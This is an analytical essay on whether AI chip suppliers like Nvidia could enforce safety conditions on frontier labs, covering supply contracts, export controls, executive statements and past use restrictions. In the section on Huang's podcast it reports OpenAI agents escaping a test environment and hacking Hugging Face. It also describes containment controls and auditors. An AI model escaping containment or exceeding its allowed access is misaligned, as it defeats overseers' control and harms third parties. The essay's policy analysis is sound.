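# Chipmakers and foundries as private enforcers of AI safety conditions

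## How AI chips reach AI developers, and what a safety condition would be

A handful of companies design and make the chips that developers use to train and run advanced AI. No one can train a large model without these chips, so the companies might be able to refuse buyers whose safety practices fall short. People disagree about whether they should. The question became topical in 2026, when executives such as Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic proposed an industry-wide slowdown and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said he would stop supplying a customer that was building unsafe AI, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026).

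A chip supplier is any company that designs, makes or sells AI chips. Several companies usually stand between a supplier and an AI developer, so whether a supplier's refusal would affect the developer depends on who has a contract with whom.

### The path of one chip

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are processors that carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia first sold GPUs for video games, and they turned out to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Data centres can link hundreds of thousands of them to work as a single computer. Nvidia designs the chips and writes much of the software that runs on them, but it hires other companies to manufacture them. Companies that design chips and sell them under their own name, such as Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD, are nevertheless usually called "chipmakers".

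The design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 lists TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea among the foundries it uses. Nvidia pays the foundries and commits to purchases far in advance. In its August quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) put its supply and capacity commitments of all kinds at $279 billion, up from $119 billion three months earlier.

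The foundry's customer is therefore the chip designer. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025. Since its founding in 1987, it has never designed or marketed a chip under its own name, a rule meant to assure customers that it will not compete with them. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind) would be a TSMC customer only if it ordered a chip of its own design. In an annual report quoted by Taipei Times (2025), TSMC wrote that its role "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses the final products. It had a motive to say so, since some of its AI chips had recently reached Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions, through intermediaries. Still, the contracts support its claim, since TSMC deals with the designer and the designer deals with everyone further down the supply chain.

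An AI processor also needs memory close beside it. Nvidia buys this itself, from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. A technique called CoWoS, which TSMC sells as a service, then joins processor chips and stacks of high-bandwidth memory in one product. Independent subcontractors, among them Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet, assemble, test and package the final goods for Nvidia. (A firm that assembles and tests finished chips is a packaging company; US rules call it an OSAT, for "outsourced semiconductor assembly and test".)

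Nvidia has been the buyer in every contract up to this point, but here it is the seller. It divides its customers into direct ones, who buy from Nvidia, and indirect ones, who buy Nvidia's products through a direct customer. Server makers, distributors and system integrators (firms that assemble equipment into a working installation) are direct customers. A server maker typically builds the chips into racks and sells the racks to a cloud provider, a company that owns data centres and rents computing to others. Some cloud providers buy from Nvidia directly. Nvidia lists AI developers as both direct and indirect customers.

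A few of these contracts cover a large part of the trade. Three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of Nvidia's revenue in the three months to April 2026, and one accounted for 16% in the following quarter. Nvidia knows less about indirect customers, whose spending it has to estimate from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. A buyer's location is also a poor guide to who will use the chips. Companies with headquarters in Taiwan, where many server makers are based, accounted for 28% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026. For the previous financial year, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from goods meant for end customers in the United States and Europe.

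Frontier labs come last in the supply chain and often buy no chips themselves. Most AI models run on computing that developers rent, mainly from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers rent because data centres cost a great deal up front and are cheaper to run at scale. In its August filing, Nvidia estimates that one unnamed "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue in the six months to July 2026. That company bought cloud services from Nvidia's customers, so its contract for that computing was with a cloud provider.

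A lab that rents computing power from a cloud provider can be among the heaviest users of Nvidia's chips without having a purchase contract with Nvidia. To bind such a lab, a chipmaker would have to bind the cloud provider and require it to put the same term into its rental contracts. Lawyers call this requirement a flow-down clause. If a server maker sits between the chipmaker and the cloud provider, the term has to pass through one more contract.

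The picture has exceptions. Some AI companies run their own data centres, and at Google a single company designs AI chips, owns the data centres and trains the models. Nvidia also has ties to labs that are not sales:

- In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee part of the lease and power payments for data centres in Ohio that OpenAI will occupy for 20 years. Nvidia's obligation has a ceiling of $105 billion, its contract is with the landlord, SB Energy, and with limited exceptions the site will hold only Nvidia's computing equipment.
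- It has promised to rent computing from certain smaller cloud providers that buy its systems, typically for six years. These promises stood at $36 billion in July 2026 and shrink as the cloud providers find other customers.
- It owns stakes in AI developers that may use its chips in the cloud.

A safety condition could in principle sit in any of these agreements as well as in a contract of sale.

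### The four parts of a safety condition

A safety condition is a term that makes supply depend on how the buyer develops, tests or secures its AI. "We will not sell to irresponsible developers" is too vague to count, because neither side could tell when the buyer had broken it. A workable condition has to specify the conduct it requires, the evidence that will show whether the buyer has complied, the sanction if the buyer has not, and who decides. The following clause is an invented example.

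> If anyone uses the Products to train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the Buyer shall ensure that the model's developer, before releasing the model or using it in its own work, (a) lets an independent evaluator test whether the model can help make mass-casualty weapons, attack computer systems or evade human control, and (b) puts in place the safeguards the evaluator requires. The Buyer shall send the Seller the evaluator's signed report within 60 days of the end of training. If no report arrives, or the report records a failure, the Seller may suspend deliveries, software updates and support until the developer fixes the problem. If the Buyer disputes the failure, a panel of three independent arbitrators shall decide, and the Seller may not suspend supply before the panel rules.

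The condition requires testing and safeguards. A supplier could instead require, for example, protection of the model against theft or a halt to training above a certain size. The wording "the Buyer shall ensure" matters because the buyer will often be a server maker or cloud provider that trains no models itself. It would have to get the same promise from its own customers.

The figure of 10²⁶ counts the arithmetic operations in a training run, and a US executive order of 2023 used the same number as a reporting threshold. It suits a contract because an outsider may be able to check it. Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers could probably use the billing records and basic technical data they already hold to tell a large training run from other work and estimate its size. But they add that without access to the customer's code and data, a provider cannot at present verify whether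 a developer ran a particular test. The sample clause therefore relies on an evaluator's signature, though someone still has to choose the evaluator and the developer has to give the evaluator access.

The sanction is a suspension, and its force depends on who imposes it. If a chipmaker stops deliveries, the buyer still has every chip it already owns. A cloud provider can restrict access to machines that are running now, which is one reason Heim and colleagues see cloud providers as possible enforcers of AI rules. Arbitrators, the seller or a government agency could decide whether the buyer has breached the condition. Arbitrators protect the buyer from a supplier that invents a breach for commercial reasons, but they add delay. Letting the seller decide would be quicker but would give it far more power over its customers.

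### Who the buyer is, where the chip sits, how the buyer develops AI

Sellers and governments already attach many conditions to AI chips, and nearly all of them concern who the buyer is or where the chip is. They might exclude companies with a Chinese parent, for example, or forbid moving the chip out of a named country. A safety condition is one that governs how the buyer develops AI. A seller can check a buyer's ownership before the sale, and an inspector can count chips in a building, but judging how a lab tests its models requires following the lab's work for as long as it uses the chips.

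Most of the existing conditions come from export controls, which are government rules that forbid sending listed goods to certain places, buyers or uses without a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department grants or refuses licences for given sales. It also publishes the Entity List, which names companies and other bodies, including Huawei, that need a licence even for many goods that others can buy freely. For some buyers and destinations, officials apply a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse a licence unless the applicant shows why the sale deserves an exception. In practice, this bars a listed company whose applications face that presumption.

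The US government first restricted exports of AI chips by destination. In August 2022 it announced licence requirements for exports to China and Russia that covered Nvidia's A100 and H100, then its main AI chips. Since October 2023, sales of chips above certain performance thresholds have also needed a licence if the buyer, or the buyer's ultimate parent, has its headquarters in China or one of a group of other restricted countries. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule by ordering through a subsidiary in Singapore. Licences can also include conditions. From February 2026 the government granted licences for small numbers of a later chip, the H200, which name specific customers in China and require an inspection in the United States before shipment. Nvidia warns investors that licences may also impose burdensome conditions on how customers install, maintain and use its products.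 Conditions on use are the closest thing in export control to the sample clause, but a lab can satisfy a rule about use without ever testing its models for danger.

Companies also set conditions on who the buyer is. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*, reports that Nvidia drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan in 2025, and that tighter customer vetting (checking who a buyer is, who stands behind it and what it will do with the product) left more than half of its earlier customers in the region without clearance to buy. Dina treats this as an existing form of the judgement that Huang would make about an unsafe developer. The comparison holds only in part, because a company can pass a check on its ownership and intended use and still be careless with the models it trains. The list is good evidence that Nvidia can turn away many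 buyers, but it does not show whether Nvidia could recognise such carelessness.

People take three positions on who should make that judgement. Some think buyers and the law are responsible for safety, and that the supplier of a general-purpose product need only obey the rules. Others want chip suppliers to set safety conditions themselves and refuse buyers who do not meet them, whether or not the law requires it. Still others want governments to set the conditions and suppliers to apply them, much as they now do with export controls.

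## What chipmakers say about responsibility for how their chips are used

Chipmakers mostly hold that developers and the law are responsible for what AI does, and that a supplier meets its own responsibility by obeying export rules. Huang's promise in October 2026 to cut off an unsafe customer departs from that view, though his caveats withdraw much of the promise.

### The case for leaving responsibility with developers

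A GPU multiplies large tables of numbers. A weather service, a film studio and a frontier lab can all use the same type of GPU, so the seller cannot tell from its design which of them will do harm. The AI model that a buyer will train usually does not exist at the time of sale, so even a suspicious seller could not inspect it. After the sale, the seller normally cannot see what runs on the chip, and customers would object if it could, because their code and data are trade secrets.

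The developer has knowledge and control that the chip seller lacks. It chooses the training data, isolates the model during tests, sees the results and decides whether to release it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which here is plainly the developer. Leaving responsibility with the developer also keeps it clear who is accountable. If Nvidia approved its buyers' safety practices, a lab whose model did damage could cite that approval in its defense. A chip company's authority is also in question, since no voter or court has asked one to decide which AI research may go ahead.

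Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, made part of this case to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023. According to the company's own account (Finkle, *NVIDIA Lends Support to Washington's Efforts to Ensure AI Safety*), he testified that existing laws already cover AI products and that developers set a model's limits when they train it. He also suggested that checking the safety of new and exceptionally large models was a natural role for regulators. The chipmakers' argument depends on this last point, because a supplier can leave safety to developers and the law only if there is law that deals with the danger.

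### Nvidia's statements from 2023 to September 2026

On the day Dally testified, Nvidia joined voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had drawn up. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others had accepted them in July, and seven more companies, including Adobe and IBM, joined along with Nvidia. The signatories promised, among other things, to test AI products before deployment and to protect models from hackers and disloyal insiders. These promises covered the AI models Nvidia develops but not its chip sales. The White House presented the commitments as a stopgap until regulations were in place.

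Three years later the US government was still relying on voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 Nvidia and several leading AI companies agreed to one that lets the government review frontier models. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the administration did not plan to publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether it mentions chip customers.

By then some AI executives were calling for a slower pace, and Huang's replies seemed to conflict. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference, he said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt they were out of control. Then, on September 18, he told CBS that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030 and called for development "as fast as we can", the phrase in the headline of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026). *Huang said pace yourselves in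 August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) treats the two remarks as opposites.

They can be reconciled. Dina reports that at the Dreamforce conference, also in September, Huang saw no need for new legislation and urged companies to move at top speed, pausing only if a product turned out to be dangerous. On this view, each developer goes at full speed until it finds a problem in its own product, and then stops. It does not wait for its rivals or a regulator, least of all for its chip supplier.

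Huang explained himself at more length to Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* in a podcast published on September 23. Much of the conversation concerned OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026), Huang saw two engineering problems. The testers had not isolated the agents properly, and the agents had not learned which ways of reaching a goal were off limits. He said that a lab should not ship a product that isn't ready, and that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability.

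Huang also said that "we have to shut the labs down" if the labs themselves declare that "there is no way to contain our experiments" (quoted in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, 2026). The remark was widely repeated without that condition. Huang's statement is a weak basis for enforcement because a lab would have to make this admission before anyone acted. His "we" could mean the government or the industry, and the quoted remarks do not mention chips.

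Klein objected that labs might not stop themselves, citing a letter in which more than 1,300 lab employees wrote that competition put each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Huang rejected the premise, saying that nobody was pushing the labs to ship untested products. Much of the chipmakers' case depends on Huang being right about this, because labs would then be free to fix the faults they find, and liability could deal with the few that do not. If the employees are right, a lab may release a model that its own staff would rather hold back, and restraint has to come from outside. Liability helps less with that problem than Huang implied, because courts usually act after the damage, and the damages from a large enough disaster could exceed what any company can pay.

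Huang did accept one outside check, third-party safety auditors. He argued that labs had their priorities backwards, because Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification while most labs put 80% into capability. He expected this to change and said that the computing used for evaluation could grow tenfold. Nvidia would sell many of the chips for that work. According to Roach (2026), in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, Huang does not reject all regulation, although he called the current alarm a "distraction".

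### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six days after the podcast, Huang signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Trump signed too, as did Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The document takes up two pages, one of them for signatures. It sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

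1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and sees that the company deals with the problems they find.

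Each company undertakes to control the models it trains itself, and none of the four layers concerns its customers. The signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the same sentence mentions customers only as people whose trust a company should earn. The accord therefore covers Nvidia's own AI models but leaves it free to sell chips to a lab that has none of the four layers. Huang had argued for much the same division of responsibility all month, and the heads of several leading labs had now signed on to it.

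The accord is also weak as law. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, points out that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, the six companies had already adopted several of the practices.

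One part of the accord could still be useful to a supplier. Labs that honour it will have reports from external auditors, which are the kind of evidence a safety condition needs. However, these reports go to the lab's own board, so a chipmaker that wanted to read one would have to ask for it in a contract.

### The October statement

Two weeks later in London, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Huang whether he would stop supplying an irresponsible developer. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he replied, in the version of Bloomberg's report that The Straits Times published. He immediately qualified this, saying that before cutting anyone off, "you would have a conversation". "We don't run other people's companies," he said, and "there's a limit to the judgment we apply" to how others use Nvidia's technology, because it is general-purpose.

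Huang did not think the present level of concern was warranted. He attributed the fears to the growing pains of young companies and called some of them "self-imposed". He proposed speeding up work on containing and monitoring AI, using AI to do the monitoring.

Huang's "yes" is still a real change. In September he left it to the labs to judge their own products, and his reported remarks did not mention withholding chips. In London he accepted that a buyer's conduct could be bad enough for Nvidia to refuse to sell to it, so he does not think that a product being general-purpose excuses every sale.

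Huang's statement, though, supplies only one of the four parts that a workable safety condition needs, the sanction. The Straits Times reports no definition of unsafe AI, no standard that a lab would have to meet, and no policy or named person at Nvidia to apply one. A lab that wanted to comply could not tell from his answer what to do. The conversation beforehand is sensible, since a supplier could easily misread an incident, but it has no deadline and no stated outcome.

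Nvidia's dealings with OpenAI give some idea of how serious an incident might have to be before Nvidia refused to supply a customer. The Hugging Face breach, a well-documented break-in by OpenAI's AI, was public by the summer of 2026, and in August Nvidia still gave its guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio data centres. Nvidia evidently did not consider the breach grounds for refusing supply. Its October promise could still be sincere, because Huang regarded the breach as an engineering fault that OpenAI could repair.

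Nvidia did pledge computing time worth $250 million that week, spread evenly over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Huang said that "AI capability and safety must advance together", according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). Nvidia's British cloud partners will provide the computing time, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*, notes that Nvidia had not yet chosen the providers or agreed commercial terms. A share will go to laboratories led by Oxford and University College London and to Imperial College London, and the research will use Nvidia's own software for running agents securely.

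Such research may well produce tools for containing agents, and a future safety condition could require labs to use them. But neither the research nor the team Nvidia is building to vet agents before deployment gives anyone a say over who receives chips. Dina describes that team as a product line, reasoning that customers will adopt more agents, and so need more chips, once they trust the agents. So far Nvidia has treated AI safety mainly as a technology to develop and sell.

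### AMD, Intel and TSMC

AMD, Intel and TSMC signed neither the 2023 commitments nor the 2026 accord. Their positions have to be inferred from their general policies and filings, which cover misuse of chips but contain little about careless AI development.

Intel has made the strongest written commitment. Its published human-rights principles begin with the usual disclaimer that Intel does not always know and cannot control what customers and end users make with its products. The principles also commit Intel to restrict or stop business with a partner if it becomes aware of a concern that the partner is using its products in human-rights abuses, and to continue the restriction until it has high confidence that the abuse is not happening. This is more definite than Huang's answer because it specifies the conduct, the sanction and the condition for resuming supply. It also shows that a chip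 company can call its products general-purpose and still promise in writing to refuse some buyers. However, Intel itself judges whether abuse is occurring and when to resume supply, and an unsafe training run is not obviously a human-rights abuse.

AMD has long warned investors in its annual reports that some of its products leave authorised channels and end up with unapproved resellers on the grey market. It presents this as a commercial problem, because hidden stocks make demand hard to forecast and discounted chips undercut its prices. A company that cannot always track its products for its own commercial purposes would find it even harder to track them for safety.

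TSMC is one step further from the chips' users than chipmakers are, so its claim to have limited knowledge of how the chips are used is more convincing than theirs. A foundry might notice a suspicious chip design, but it can't tell from the design how carefully an AI lab will later test its models.

### What chipmakers said about Russian weapons

The war in Ukraine has already made the general-purpose argument harder to defend. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, investigators who took apart Russian missiles and drones found many American chips inside. In September 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned executives from AMD, Intel, Analog Devices and Texas Instruments about these findings. The companies condemned this use of their products. They said they had stopped selling to Russia and obeyed export law, and that the chips had reached Russia through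 resellers beyond their control. The subcommittee's majority staff faulted them for weak oversight of their distributors.

The companies and the staff were partly talking about different duties. The companies defended themselves against the charge that they should have known where each chip went, which is nearly impossible for cheap parts that are resold several times. The staff made the more modest complaint that sellers should examine their distribution channels more closely once they learn that chips are being diverted.

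In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians filed a similar complaint in Texas against Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser Electronics, claiming that the companies' negligence had let chips reach the weapons that injured them or killed their relatives. Such a claim is hard to win because the plaintiffs have to establish both that a chip seller owes a duty of care to strangers and that its carelessness caused their injuries, even though smugglers, a weapons factory and an army all acted in between. A victim of an unsafe AI model who sued a chipmaker would face much the same difficulties, with the developer's decisions coming between the chip sale and the injury.

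### Ordinary buyers and a few very large ones

The general-purpose argument is strong for ordinary buyers. Nvidia cannot track the work of every university, bank and start-up that uses its GPUs, and few of them could train a frontier model. Asking each one for a safety audit would be expensive and prevent very little harm.

The argument is weaker for frontier labs, because there are few of them and much about them is public. Nvidia already tracks what one such company's rented computing is worth to Nvidia, and it has a financial stake in AI developers through shares and the Ohio guarantee, so it has good reason to study its customers. It can also learn of a serious failure without looking inside the chips. Huang could discuss the Hugging Face breach in detail because OpenAI and others had described it publicly.

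Nvidia would still miss a good deal. It would learn of a breach only afterward, and it is hard to tell from outside a lab whether staff skipped a test. Even large buyers can be opaque, as shown by the dispute over Megaspeed, a big Singapore-based customer suspected of helping Chinese companies obtain chips. But Nvidia's limited view is partly its own choice, since it has campaigned against laws that would require tracking or shut-off functions in its chips.

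None of this refutes the claim that developers are best placed to prevent harm, but that claim does not imply that suppliers have no duty. Alcohol is also a general-purpose product in a sense, and a drunk driver is to blame for the crash, but many US states let the victim sue a bar that kept serving a visibly drunk customer. The bar does not have to investigate every customer, because its duty begins only when someone shows signs of being drunk. A chipmaker could accept a similar duty for a handful of labs without monitoring all its customers.

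A harder problem is that chipmakers would have to decide what counts as a warning sign, and experts disagree widely about this. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance of societal destruction from AI at 10%, and Huang told Klein that it was irresponsible to say so. A chipmaker might refuse to supply most frontier labs if it shared Hinton's fears, or none of them if it shared Huang's confidence. Huang's remark about the limits of Nvidia's judgement is therefore a better defence than his remark about general-purpose chips. But a chipmaker that distrusts its own judgement could rely on an independent auditor's, and Huang has said that labs should have such auditors.

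## The case for suppliers setting safety conditions themselves

Few people have argued publicly that chip suppliers should impose safety conditions on their own initiative. In the best-known related proposal, made in 2023 by Google DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, the government would impose the condition and Nvidia would only apply it. Reuters quoted him as saying, "The US should mandate that any consumer of Nvidia chips signs up" to at least that year's voluntary commitments. An online post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, argues that "this scarce, increasingly-valuable resource should be leveraged as a bottleneck". It would put the condition in the hardware rather than the terms of sale, using GPUs that load a model only if it meets some requirement.

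In the voluntary, contractual version, only the first step, the scarcity of suitable chips, comes from the post. The other steps are inferences from how the chip trade works.

### The argument step by step

Very few companies sell chips suited to frontier training, and Nvidia sells most of those chips. A term in Nvidia's contracts could therefore reach most frontier labs, directly or through their cloud providers.

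The largest buyers are also few, so Nvidia could write a safety condition into a handful of big contracts without imposing it on other customers.

These buyers also order repeatedly, because Nvidia releases a new generation of data-centre chips about once a year and a lab that misses one has to train on slower machines than its rivals. The prospect of losing the next order is already a serious threat, so Nvidia would not have to repossess any chips. It could also start with a mild penalty, such as delaying a shipment.

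Contracts can also change faster than laws. If evaluators found a new kind of danger, a supplier could require a test for it in the next round of orders.

All this shows at most that a supplier could act. The reason it should is the competitive pressure that lab employees described in their letter. A lab that binds itself falls behind, but a condition that binds every large buyer at once burdens each of them roughly equally. A supplier common to all the labs could assure each one that its rivals are bound too, without waiting for a legislature. If the danger is grave and no law deals with it, the supplier arguably has some duty to use this position.

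The argument depends on whether a supplier can dictate how buyers use its products. Huang's "yes" in October is only a promise, but Nvidia has imposed such restrictions at least three times before.

### The ban on gaming cards in data centres

Nvidia sells its GeForce graphics cards mainly to gamers. Like all GPUs, they need a driver, the software a computer uses to control the card. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the driver licence for GeForce and the related Titan cards to say that the software was "not licensed for datacenter deployment". It made an exception for blockchain processing, which *Nvidia Bars Use of its Consumer Video Cards in Data Centers* (Morris, 2018) describes as mainly cryptocurrency mining.

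Nvidia put the restriction in the driver software's licence, so it applied to cards that buyers already owned. Such a licence also binds whoever installs the driver, however many resellers the card has passed through. That would help a supplier whose chips reach labs through server makers and cloud providers.

Nvidia's stated motive was reliability. A spokesperson told the technology site The Register that the company had never designed these cards to run around the clock in stacked racks. But The Register's *Nvidia* (2018) pointed out that a top GeForce card cost $699, while Nvidia's Tesla V100, built for data centres, cost over $9,000. The V100 was about 20 times faster at high-precision arithmetic, but some researchers did not need that precision. DatacenterDynamics reported that many people saw the clause as a way to make customers buy the more expensive cards. The blockchain exception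 supports this view, because mining also runs around the clock in racks, and miners, who need cheap cards to make a profit, would probably not have bought a Tesla anyway.

Nvidia enforced the ban at least once, and it got results within three weeks of revising the licence, far faster than a legislature usually acts. Sakura Internet, a large Japanese hosting company, rented out servers with Titan X cards. According to a machine translation of Sakura's notice to customers, published by TechPowerUp, Nvidia revised the licence on November 30 and then wrote to Sakura, arguing that downloading the driver onto those servers infringed its copyright. By December 21 Sakura had suspended new orders for those servers.

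Nvidia was more flexible elsewhere, telling The Register that it did not intend to stop researchers working below data-centre scale and would decide other cases individually. When asked what counted as a data centre, a company spokesperson conceded that there were many types.

The ban is still in force, and Nvidia's *Driver License Agreement* (2025) no longer contains the blockchain exception. Any breach automatically ends a user's rights, and users must give Nvidia information it reasonably requests to verify compliance. As written, the agreement specifies the prohibited conduct, the evidence Nvidia can request and the penalty for a breach, as a workable safety condition would.

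Enforcement looks patchy. In *GeForce Software Licence*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a start-up founder asked why other hosts were openly renting out GeForce cards and was told that anyone who did so in a data centre was violating the licence. Yet Runpod's *Rent NVIDIA RTX 5090 GPUs from $1.39/hr* advertises a recent GeForce card for "large-scale AI training". Unless Runpod has a private arrangement with Nvidia, Nvidia is tolerating an open breach.

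### The brake on cryptocurrency mining

In 2021 cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards faster than Nvidia could supply them, using the cards to run the calculations that earned new units of Ethereum. Nvidia responded with a limiter, first on the GeForce RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed from 40–45 million calculations a second to 20–25 million. Nvidia aimed to discourage miners and leave more cards for gamers, according to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*.

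Nvidia enforced this restriction technically, without relying on anyone to obey a contract. It described "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's built-in software) that was supposed to prevent removal. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* soon reported social media claims that a modification restored full speed. Nvidia itself then published a developer driver that, in its own words, "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and switched the limiter off in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but miners could go on sharing copies, as PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* noted. Nvidia issued a second version of the limiter for cards shipped from mid-May, according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief*.

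Nvidia dropped its crypto-mining limiter in autumn 2022, about a month after Ethereum stopped using graphics cards. PC Gamer called the limiter "mostly meaningless" (*Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*).

Nvidia has since publicly opposed such controls, writing in a blog post that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and that hard-coded, single-point controls are always a bad idea. The limiter was a control that Nvidia built into its own products to discourage a lawful use, although buyers knew about it and it was not a remote kill switch.

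### The safety clause in Nvidia's model licences

Nvidia also releases its own AI models for others to download. One clause in its model licences came closer to a safety condition than either restriction on graphics cards, because it governed how other developers built AI.

The first version of the *Open Model License*, which Nvidia (2024) published in June of that year, had no clause about safety guardrails. It encouraged users to limit harm and prohibited only uses that were already illegal. By April 2025 Nvidia (2025) had added that anyone who chose to "bypass, disable, reduce the efficacy of, or circumvent" a safety guardrail would automatically lose the right to use the model. A guardrail could be as modest as the face-blurring filter, one of a set that Nvidia supplied with its Cosmos 1.0 video models. In October 2025 Nvidia softened the clause to let users remove a guardrail if they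 replaced it with a "substantially similar" one suited to their purpose.

Nvidia then began to drop the clause. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that Nvidia had released its Nemotron 3 Super model under the October licence, and explained that the clause was meant to stop people from removing safety features for malicious ends. By August, Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026) listed the same model under a different licence. That licence, reproduced in ScanCode LicenseDB's *NVIDIA Nemotron Open Model License* (2025), has no guardrail clause and makes the user's rights irrevocable unless the user sues over patents or copyright. The Reddit user JockY welcomed the end of the "rug-pull clauses", terms under which users might suddenly lose a model they had built on.

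In May 2026 Nvidia went further and adopted OpenMDW-1.1, a standard licence from the Linux Foundation, for future releases in four families of models. An Nvidia vice president called it "a simpler, more consistent standard" (Linux Foundation, 2026). The licence lets people use a model "without restriction". Nvidia models carried it by August 19, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026). The guardrail clause remains in some other licences, including the *NVIDIA Community Model License*.

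It is unclear whether Nvidia ever enforced the clause. It would have had trouble detecting a breach, since people can run a downloaded model on their own machines. The *NVIDIA AI Product Agreement*, which covers some of its commercial AI software, addresses this problem by requiring customers to report suspected misuse in writing. A chip contract could include the same requirement.

### Whose sales the restrictions protected

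Nvidia's ban on using its gaming cards in data centres protected sales of a data-centre card that cost more than ten times as much, and the ban has lasted nine years. Its limiter on cryptocurrency mining protected its standing with gamers, its oldest customers. The limiter cost Nvidia little, because cards were so scarce that gamers would buy whatever miners did not. Nvidia also sold separate cards for mining. It removed the limiter when there was no more mining to limit.

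The guardrail clause did not protect chip sales. If anything, it worked against them, because a freely usable model attracts developers who then need hardware to run it. Nvidia has removed the clause from its newest licences.

This record weakens the analogy with a safety condition. Nvidia has shown that it can write a restriction on use, apply it to goods already sold and make a sizeable company comply within weeks. It has not shown that it will keep up a restriction that costs it money, and a serious safety condition could lose it orders from its largest customers. Sakura also needed Nvidia far more than Nvidia needed Sakura, and it is less clear that Nvidia has the same advantage over a customer that provides a fifth of its revenue.

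### The objection from private power

Even a willing supplier might be the wrong body to set safety conditions. If many companies sold AI chips, a buyer refused by one could go to another. When one company dominates, its refusal comes close to a ban on building frontier AI, and unelected executives impose it without a hearing or an appeal. The case for voluntary conditions cannot easily escape this objection, because the scarcity of suppliers that would make a condition effective also makes the dominant company's power worrying.

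Defenders of supplier-set safety conditions can reply that Nvidia already decides which labs get ahead, since in a shortage each chip it sells to one lab is unavailable to the others. That is true, but allocating chips by price and order date does not require Nvidia to judge anyone's research.

Expertise is a second problem. Nvidia knows how to train large models, and its biggest Nemotron model has about 560 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). But judging whether a rival's unreleased model could escape its test environment is a different skill, and experience with blurring faces in generated video would be of little help.

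Nvidia could also abuse the power for commercial gain. It might excuse a lab in which it owns shares, or write a condition that its own software for running agents already satisfies. The data-centre ban shows why this is a concern. Nvidia gave a technical reason for a rule that also steered customers to a more expensive product, and then handled exceptions privately. Competition law restrains this kind of abuse, but it also creates risks for an honest supplier.

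### Leaving the supplier only the sanction

A supplier could meet much of this criticism by leaving the safety judgement to others. Its contract would require an independent auditor to report on whether the lab met a standard written by an outside body. If the lab failed the audit, the supplier would suspend deliveries until it passed. Nvidia's staff, for example, would not have to evaluate a model or see a lab's secrets.

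Card networks already do something similar. Visa, Mastercard and others require shops that accept their cards to meet a common data-security standard, and the largest merchants generally need a formal assessment each year. This shows that private companies can enforce a technical standard on a very large scale when they control something every merchant needs. However, the card networks founded the body that writes the standard, so it is not really independent of them.

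For chips, an outside audit would largely solve the problem of expertise. It would also reduce favouritism if the condition covered every buyer above a published size, including labs in which Nvidia holds shares, and if a failed audit led to suspension without Nvidia's approval. An auditor the lab chooses and pays may still be lenient.

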